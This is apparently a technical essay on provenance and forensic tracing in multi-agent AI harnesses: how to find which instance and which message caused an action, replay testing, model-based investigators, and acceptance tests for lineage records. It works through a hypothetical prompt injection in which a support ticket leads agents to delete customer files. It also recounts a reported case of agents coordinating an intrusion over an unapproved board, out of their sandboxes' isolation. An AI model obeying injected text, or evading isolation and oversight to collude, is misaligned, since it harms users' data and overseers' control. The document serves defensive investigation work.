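MORSE's assumption about timing is reasonable for an exploit against a web server. But an agent that reads "when the tests pass, delete the old accounts" may follow the instruction an hour later, because the text is as readable on turn 180 as it was on turn 3.

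MORSE's score rises too quickly to link a command to what the agent read, even if the model responds immediately. Suppose A2 reads a malicious web page and the model takes five seconds to request a command. By then, the harness's score has risen from 0 to almost exactly 0.75, so the command looks unrelated to the page.

The model's response also arrives over the network, and Hossain and colleagues gave all network addresses a low score. Every response would therefore make the harness suspicious again just before it ran a command, and MORSE would flag every command. If the company instead marked the model provider's address as trusted, the page's influence would fade before the response arrived, and MORSE would flag almost no commands.

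Another problem is that MORSE would score A2's shell command as clean from the start. When a benign process starts a trusted program, MORSE resets the data score to 1, because the new program replaces everything in memory. But the new program still receives the command line, which the agent's model wrote after reading the page.

MORSE has a better rule for command interpreters such as Python, which run whatever script they read. When an interpreter reads a suspicious file, MORSE treats it as having loaded suspicious code and applies no decay or attenuation to the process. A model can also follow instructions in text it reads, so it makes sense to treat an agent the same way. The harness could score each message in the context and give every turn the lowest score among them. An agent would remain suspect until the suspicious text left its context, and a summary of that text would inherit its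 score.

This rule is much safer, but it brings back the dependency explosion. Any agent that reads one untrusted web page would remain suspect for the rest of that context. The rule could help in deciding which instances to examine, but it can't identify the message that led to a particular deletion.

### Reducing the number of suspects

Small, fresh contexts are the simplest remedy. Splitting 200 turns among ten spawned instances cuts the possible dependencies within their contexts from 20,100 to 2,100. The benefit depends on what the instances pass to one another, because an instruction from the first can still reach the last if each one writes a free-text report for the next.

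**Typed hand-offs** restrict these reports. When A1 counts files, the harness could accept only a whole number and a folder from a fixed list. A malicious file name could then make the count wrong, but it could not put the sentence "delete this folder" into A0's context. But A1 also couldn't report anything unexpected, such as a folder with damaged files. Typed hand-offs therefore suit counting and checking better than open-ended research.

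**Recorded context hashes** let an investigator rule out messages that were not in the context on a given turn, but they don't remove any dependencies. The hashes are also necessary for a reliable replay.

Replaying an action with one input removed comes closest to testing whether that input caused it. Lee and colleagues mention earlier systems that could rerun a whole machine from a checkpoint and skip the part an attack had affected. For an agent, the investigator restores the context from before the action, removes one message and calls the model again. The harness must intercept any tool calls and return stored results where it has them, or the replay could delete the file a second time.

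Model output usually varies from run to run, so a single replay proves little. If the model requests the deletion in 18 of 20 runs with the message and 1 of 20 without it, the message almost certainly mattered. Removing each of 180 messages in turn would take 3,600 runs, at 20 runs per message. If only one message is responsible, the investigator can remove half the remaining candidates at a time and find it in about 8 rounds, or 160 runs.

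Replay can still mislead. If two messages contain the same instruction, removing only one changes nothing, so the investigator might wrongly clear both. Removing half the context may also delete a file path the agent needed, causing it to stop for an unrelated reason. Replay also depends on the original model, which may no longer be available.

**Inferred links** need no new model calls and can work on old logs. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, rebuild the connections between an agent's tool calls from the contents of its log. Write *K*(*e*) for the identifying strings in an earlier tool result *e*, such as file names and web addresses, and *R*(*c*) for the references in the arguments of a later call *c*. AgentTrails adds a link when

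*K*(*e*) ∩ *R*(*c*) ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one string appears in both. It stores weaker matches, such as shared search terms, as candidates. A language model can then propose changes to the graph, and the software rejects any that put an effect before its cause. The three kinds of link stay distinguishable, which is important for an investigation, because an exact match on a file path is much stronger evidence than a model's guess.

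Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct links by hand in 10 logs. They call the early results promising but haven't yet published an accuracy figure.

Even an accurate version could point to the wrong source. Suppose a web page tells an agent to delete the oldest customer's files, and the agent lists the folders to find the path. The deletion matches the folder listing, which supplied the path, but nothing in its arguments came from the page. Inferred links show where an agent got its data better than they show why it acted. An investigator can use them to find likely causes and then test those by replay.

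### Language models as investigators

Companies have started to give part of this search to language models. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SHERAGENT*, built a system for the security team of a large internet company. It starts from an alert and repeats three steps:

1. A model fills in a database query from a set of templates, to find what led to the current event.
2. The model picks up to three of the results to follow, using details such as command lines and file paths.
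3. The system adds them to a tree, checks whether they make sense together, and then stops or chooses the next branch.

The templates let SherAgent search for a name when a link is missing. In one case, the log had no record of Python opening a script. SherAgent found the script's name in Python's command line, worked out that someone had renamed it from a text file, and traced that file to a downloaded archive. It labels links that fill such gaps "potential correlation". A lineage investigation should keep this label in its final report because these links are hypotheses.

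The team compared SherAgent with the company's earlier model-based tool and three academic systems on 175 solvable cases, 125 of which had gaps in their logs:

| System | Found the attack's entry point |
|---|---|
| SherAgent | 92.2% |
| The company's earlier tool | 61.1% |
| DepImpact, the best academic system | 28.5% |

DepImpact found the entry point in all 50 cases with complete logs, though it often listed wrong ones too. It did not find the entry point in any case with gaps in the logs, so SherAgent's advantage was mostly in handling missing records. SherAgent examined an average of 136 nodes per case and kept 14, at a cost of about 10 cents.

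The team also included 25 cases that nobody could solve from the logs. SherAgent wrongly reported success in 2 or 3 of them, depending on the run, while the earlier tool did so in 17 to 22. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair because they chose these cases from the earlier tool's false successes. Three runs of SherAgent gave the same result in 88.5 percent of cases, so important investigations are worth running more than once.

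ANCHOR, presented in *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026), gives the model examples of normal activity on the machines and a running list of confirmed findings. An earlier system without such examples described the use of `vmstat`, a routine monitoring command, as an attacker gathering information.

On one set of FreeBSD logs, ANCHOR found 14 of 16 known signs of an attack, such as malicious files and addresses, but assigned only 6 of the 16 to the right stage. The earlier system, using the same model, found 7 and assigned 4 to the right stage. ANCHOR did much worse on two sets of Android logs, finding 3 of 14 signs in one and 7 of 18 in the other. ANCHOR seems useful for collecting evidence, but an investigator should check its timeline of the attack.

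Neither team tested its system on agent logs, which are likely to be harder to investigate because an agent's normal behavior changes with each task, while a company's servers do similar things every day. Agent logs also contain the text that misled the agent. Li and colleagues warn that an attacker could put misleading text in a command line to confuse SherAgent, and a malicious web page saved in an agent's transcript could confuse an investigating model without extra effort from the attacker. The investigating model should therefore have no tools that can make changes, and a person should check each link it reports against the original record.

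### Ancestry is not influence

A lineage search can follow every creator link correctly and still miss which agents influenced which. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unapproved shared message board. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done.

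According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and July 13, even though they ran in separate sandboxes meant to isolate them. A spawn tree would not show this communication. If the same evaluation software had started all the agents, the tree would show about 1,200 separate branches under that software, which would look like their only connection.

Adding a link between every pair of agents that used the board would be no better. It would create 719,400 links (1,200 × 1,199 / 2), most of which would probably mean very little. A useful record has a node for each message, with one link from the agent that wrote it and one to each agent whose tool call returned it. An investigator could then see that an agent had received a particular message before it acted, and test by replay whether the message made a difference.

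The reverse error is also possible, because an instance's ancestor can have had no influence on the action in question. If A0 had started A2 with a fresh context and a harmless task, and A2 had then read a malicious page on its own, A0 would still be A2's creator, but the page would have caused the deletion.

### From the deleted file back to its source

In the case of the deleted customer file, A2 did inherit A0's context, so the search has to continue into A0's messages. Suppose that 6 of the 14 messages A2 inherited came from outside the model: an employee's request and five tool results. Suppose also that A1 had read 40 folder listings by the time A2 ran its command. The search then goes like this:

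| Starting from | Possible sources | Evidence that narrows them down | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deletion | Every process in container `c-4d19` | The host's record of PID 48213 and A3's tool call | A3 |
| A3's tool call | A project file, a folder listing and the task text | Only the task text asks for a deletion | The task text in `j-881` |
| `j-881` | A0, A1 and A2, with 46 outside inputs between them | The job number in the output of A2's tool call | A2, with 6 outside inputs |
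| A2's tool call | The employee's request and five tool results | Reading them, then replay | The request and a support ticket |

A search based on processes alone would stop at process 4120, leaving all 46 outside inputs as possible causes. The harness's record rules out A1's 40 listings, because A1 hadn't yet reported to A0 when A2 forked.

The investigator reads the remaining six inputs. The employee had asked A0 to "clear out old test data". Message 11 was a support ticket from someone outside the company, which said that the accounts in the north folder had closed and their files could go. The investigator replays A2's turn 20 times with each version of the context:

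| Context | Runs in which A2 queued the deletion of customer files |
|---|---|
| Complete | 19 of 20 |
| Without the ticket | 0 of 20 |
| Without the employee's request | 1 of 20 |

Without the ticket, A2 cleaned up only the test data, and without the request, it usually asked what to clean up. Both messages therefore contributed, but only the ticket led the agents to the customer files. The investigator can report that A3 deleted the file, A2 requested the deletion, and A0 passed on the ticket and told A2 to go ahead.

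A forward search from the ticket then shows what else it may have affected. The search rules out A1, because A1 didn't inherit the conversation. Other instances may have opened the same ticket, so the investigator should search every harness log for the ticket number.

The search also finds A0 itself, which someone resumed the next day. Message 11 is still in A0's context unless compaction has removed it, so A0 could ask for the same cleanup again. Whoever is using A0 should stop it and continue from a copy that ends at message 10.

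## Testing whether a lineage record is complete and correct

The search for the deleted file relied on a complete record, but an incomplete record can look just as orderly. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, found an example in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three at once, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the refusal. It handles some invalid calls the same way. As a result, 19 of 28 runs with one model had tool calls missing from their records. Nobody had tampered with the records, and the team noticed the gaps only because it kept a second log outside the harness.

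A company can find such faults by starting instances whose lineage it already knows and comparing the record with the truth.

### An acceptance test

*ProvMark* tests whether a provenance recorder captures a process's system calls. It runs two nearly identical programs, one of which makes an extra system call, and subtracts one provenance graph from the other. Whatever remains is what the recorder captured for that call, and if nothing remains, the recorder probably missed it. OPUS, a recorder that intercepts calls to a standard library, captured fork and vfork but missed clone.

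ProvMark works only if a program behaves the same way every time, which agents rarely do. A test for agents can get around this by replacing the model with a script:

1. Write a plan that lists every instance, its creator, its kind of derivation, how it ends and any boundary it crosses.
2. Have the script return fixed tool calls, and put a unique label in each task text so that testers can match the record to the plan.
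3. Run the plan on the production setup. The script logs every label it receives, as evidence of which instances really ran.
4. When everything has finished, shut down the harness and rebuild the graph from the stored record alone.
5. Compare the graph with the plan and the script's log.

The plan should cover at least these cases:

| What varies | Cases |
|---|---|
| Derivation | Start, spawn, fork, separately running copy |
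| Exit | Finished, failed, timed out, stopped by a user, stopped by the parent, harness killed |
| Boundary | None, new process, queued or scheduled job, container, another machine |
| Events that must not create an instance | Restart, resumption, compaction, change of model |

If agents from several organizations take part, the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, is the obvious choice to run the test across all of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes that operator responsible for keeping the agents' audit trails coherent.

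### Scoring the result

Suppose the plan includes 500 spawns, and each new instance runs four shell commands. The record contains 490 of the new instances. It lists the right creator for 470 of them, a wrong creator for 8 and no creator for 12. The kernel's log contains all 2,000 commands, but 70 of them match no instance in the record.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edge recall | Correct recorded links / true links | 470 / 500 = 94% |
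| Edge precision | Correct recorded links / all recorded links | 470 / 478 ≈ 98.3% |
| Orphan rate | Recorded instances with no creator / recorded instances | 12 / 490 ≈ 2.4% |
| Unexplained-action rate | Actions with no matching instance / all logged actions | 70 / 2,000 = 3.5% |

The 10 missing instances don't affect the orphan rate, so a recorder that lost every trace of an instance could still have a perfect orphan rate. But those instances account for 40 of the 70 unexplained commands. This makes the unexplained-action rate especially useful in production, where nobody has the list of true links needed to calculate recall.

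An investigator needs every link in a chain, so even a recall of 94 percent can leave many chains incomplete. If losses were independent, a five-link chain would be intact only 0.94⁵ ≈ 73 percent of the time.

Overall recall can also hide a total failure in one combination of exit and boundary. Six exits and five boundaries make 30 combinations, so a test of 500 spawns has about 16 in each. If the recorder missed all 16 spawns into containers whose harness was then killed, overall recall would still be 96.8 percent. Testers should therefore report each combination separately, although such small samples give weaker evidence. At 95 percent confidence, passing 500 out of 500 rules out a failure rate above about 0.6 percent, while passing 16 out of 16 rules out only a rate above 17 percent.

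A wrong link is worse than a missing one, so it seems reasonable to require 100 percent precision and accept lower recall if the record marks every gap.

The test also has to run at realistic load. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, generated known numbers of events, such as 50,000 process creations, and counted how many each recorder kept. The four tools that build provenance graphs lost 90 to 100 percent in most workloads. CamFlow kept every process creation but lost about 95 percent of events in the network and file tests. Only eAudit lost nothing, and it outputs a raw stream of events instead of a graph. Counting events doesn't show whether the links are right, because a recorder could keep all 50,000 process creations and list the wrong parent for each.

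### Checks that keep running

An acceptance test applies only to the software and settings that the company tested. An update the next morning could break the record, so some checks have to run all the time:

| Check | What an alarm could mean | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in the sequence numbers | A record disappeared after the harness numbered it | Events that the harness never numbered |
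| A rising loss counter | A buffer is full | Losses at a stage with no counter |
| A child with no creator | A derivation event is missing, or a queue dropped the identifier | A wrong creator |
| An action with no instance | An instance or a tool call is missing from the record | Actions that no recorder captured |
| A disagreement between the kernel and harness records | Either record is wrong or incomplete | Events missing from both |

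Only the last two checks compare the harness's record with something the harness didn't write. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that some independent evidence of this kind is necessary. Applied to lineage, the argument compares a history in which the harness logged every instance with one that differs only in having an extra, unlogged instance. Both histories produce the same log, so nobody can safely conclude from the log alone that it is complete, even if it is signed and hash-chained.

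Showing that a record is incomplete takes much less evidence than showing that it is complete. One model request shown to have come from an unrecorded instance is enough. Zhao therefore gives auditors three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. If a server has lost its log for the hour in question, the verdict is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing log instead of reporting a violation.

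Dai and colleagues tested how well a second record works in practice. Their sandbox kept its own ledger of the traffic between harness and model and of the processes that ran, which they compared with the harness's record. Anything missing from the harness's record was an omission, and anything in it that was missing from the ledger was a fabrication.

With rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. When the team made a harness omit or invent messages as it ran, the harness's own hash chain still verified on all 28 false records, so it detected none of them.

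Careful reading did not detect altered records reliably enough to replace a ledger. The most cautious model examiner flagged 49 percent of altered records and 5 percent of clean ones. Another model flagged 85 percent of altered records but also 42 percent of clean ones. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37 percent of altered records and 10 percent of clean ones.

The experiment altered messages, tool calls and tool outputs, so it doesn't show how often a ledger would expose a wrong creator. A company could extend the method by sending all model requests through a gateway that the harness doesn't control. The gateway would log each request with a hash of its context, and every request should then match a recorded instance. *Right to History* (2026) similarly suggests using eBPF traces to check the actions that an agent declares.

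### Six failures to test for

Attacks on process recorders have exposed weaknesses that ordinary faults can also trigger. Each has an equivalent for agents:

| Failure | Example with agents | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A false parent | The record names the queue worker as A3's creator | Start instances through every service and compare the recorded creators with the plan |
| An unrecorded channel | Two instances exchange notes through a pipe or a message board | Send a harmless, unique marker through each channel and look for its path in the graph |
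| An overloaded recorder | Spawns go missing during a busy minute | Repeat the plan at increasing rates and count the known events |
| Behavior that resembles normal activity | A filter discards a deletion because it looks like routine cleanup | Hide a test deletion among ordinary tasks, leave the filters on, and ask an investigator to trace it |
| False unit boundaries | The record assigns part of A2's work to A1 | Compare the boundaries with a trace made outside the harness |
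| An altered log | Someone removes a spawn and signs the log again | Remove, change and add known records in a copy, and see whether the audit finds each one |

The channel test needs a marker for every channel, because different recorders miss different events. Of the three recorders that ProvMark tested with default settings, only OPUS recorded a pipe being created, and only CamFlow recorded data being copied from one pipe to another.

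For altered logs, Zhao proposes a harder version of the test that also removes the independent record in some trials. In those trials, the auditor should answer "undecidable", and the test would count how often the auditor wrongly reports a violation instead. Nobody has run this test yet.

False boundaries between execution units are the hardest failure to notice. Tools that divide a long-running program into these units usually infer the boundaries from its log entries and system calls. *Validating the Integrity of Audit Logs Against Execution Repartitioning Attacks* (Yagemann, Noureddine and colleagues, 2021) showed that a compromised program can make those entries and calls misleading. The graph may then link an attack to an innocent user's request instead of the request that caused it, even if the logs are tamper-evident.

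Their defense, MARSARA, uses a feature of ordinary processors to trace which instructions a program runs. It compares this trace with the paths the program took when the tool first learned where its units of work begin and end. If a log entry came from an unexpected part of the program, MARSARA ignores it when dividing the work into units. Two units therefore stay joined when the boundary between them is doubtful, which gives an investigator more to read but keeps the link to the attacker.

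In tests on 14 programs, MARSARA kept the full history of every attack. It brought back at most 2.82 percent of the false dependencies that the division into units had removed, and its average overhead was 8.7 percent.

A processor trace wouldn't show where one agent instance ends and another begins, because the harness runs the same code for all of them. For agents, the gateway's log is a closer equivalent. If the harness recorded A2 as a spawn with a fresh context, but A2's first request contained 14 of A0's messages, the record would be wrong about what A2 inherited. As with MARSARA, the safe response is to keep the possible link to A0 until someone explains the mismatch.

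### How researchers have evaluated process forensics

In a 2023 systematization of knowledge (SoK) paper, Inam, Chen and colleagues reviewed two decades of work on provenance auditing. They found very little evidence that anyone could verify whether a recorder captures the events it should. They also wrote that researchers had "largely waived away" active attacks on the auditing systems.

Most published results on log reduction, which discards records to save space, came from the developers' own tests, often on private data. Inam and colleagues therefore rebuilt eight methods and ran them on public data from DARPA's staged attacks. One method, LogGC, did worse than its developers had reported because the data lacked many process-exit and file-close events. An agent record that omitted exits could distort a comparison of methods in the same way.

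The results also show why the filters should stay on during an acceptance test. After the most aggressive method removed 92 percent of one log, the DeepLog detector found 14 percent of attack sequences, down from 87 percent.

These public datasets don't include a definitive list of correct answers. *ORCHID* (2024) notes that DARPA described the attacks in words but didn't label the individual events. Inam and colleagues created their own labels by tracing back from each documented step and removing false links by hand. Different teams can easily produce different labels this way. An acceptance test avoids this problem because the testers write the plan first.

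Detecting an attack is also a poor measure of whether anyone could investigate it. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) retested several detectors under one set of rules. Some raised an alert for an attack but gave too little information about the processes involved to support an investigation.

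*CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language-model agents investigate attacks. It gives them the defenders' logs from 450 staged attack samples, 132 of which have several steps. The agents get no clues about the attack and have to rebuild it as a graph. A judge model compares each graph with a reference and gives it five scores from 0 to 1. The best score for the order and causes of the steps was 0.65, and the best for the individual entities and links was 0.61.

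In one case, an agent system linked Python to a program that Bash had started, even though the audit log listed the right parent. CyberClear therefore measures how well an agent reads a log, not whether the log is complete. Its references are also limited because a language model derived them from the attackers' logs, though another model and human experts then checked them. The judge's scores, however, agreed closely with those of two human experts.

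A company that wants to use a model as an investigator could give it the record from the acceptance test. If the stored record has the right link but the model's report doesn't, the model misread the record.

### How far staged attacks carry over to agents

Some results should carry over well, because whether a recorder captures clone calls and how many events per second it can store depend on the kernel and the load rather than on who started the program. An agent compiling software creates processes the same way a person does.

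Results that depend on normal behavior are much less likely to transfer, and they vary even between staged datasets. The log-reduction method that removed the most data overall discarded 96 percent of Firefox's events in one DARPA dataset but 21 percent in another. The machines in these exercises were also quite unlike a modern agent server. According to *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025), one widely used dataset comes from a single computer running Ubuntu 12.04, a 2012 version of Linux.

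Staged attacks also have an intruder, whose programs and network addresses usually differ from everyone else's. The customer file disappeared through an authorized harness, an ordinary queue and a normal file operation, and a detector could score well on the DARPA data yet flag none of these. Those datasets record processes, so they can't be used to test whether a tool separates A1 from A2 inside process 4120.

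Evidence from agents suggests that companies should worry about ordinary faults at least as much as attacks. When Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with their ledger, they found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. But the runs were coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, so they are weak evidence about an instance that runs for days or starts hundreds of others.

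A company can fill part of this gap by adding test instances with known lineage to its real workload. For example, every hour a test instance on the first machine could queue a job that starts a second instance in a container, and the second instance would delete a dummy file. A program outside the harness would try to trace the deletion back to the first instance using the stored record, and alert someone if it couldn't. The test follows the same route as A2's request to A3, under whatever load the machines have at the time.
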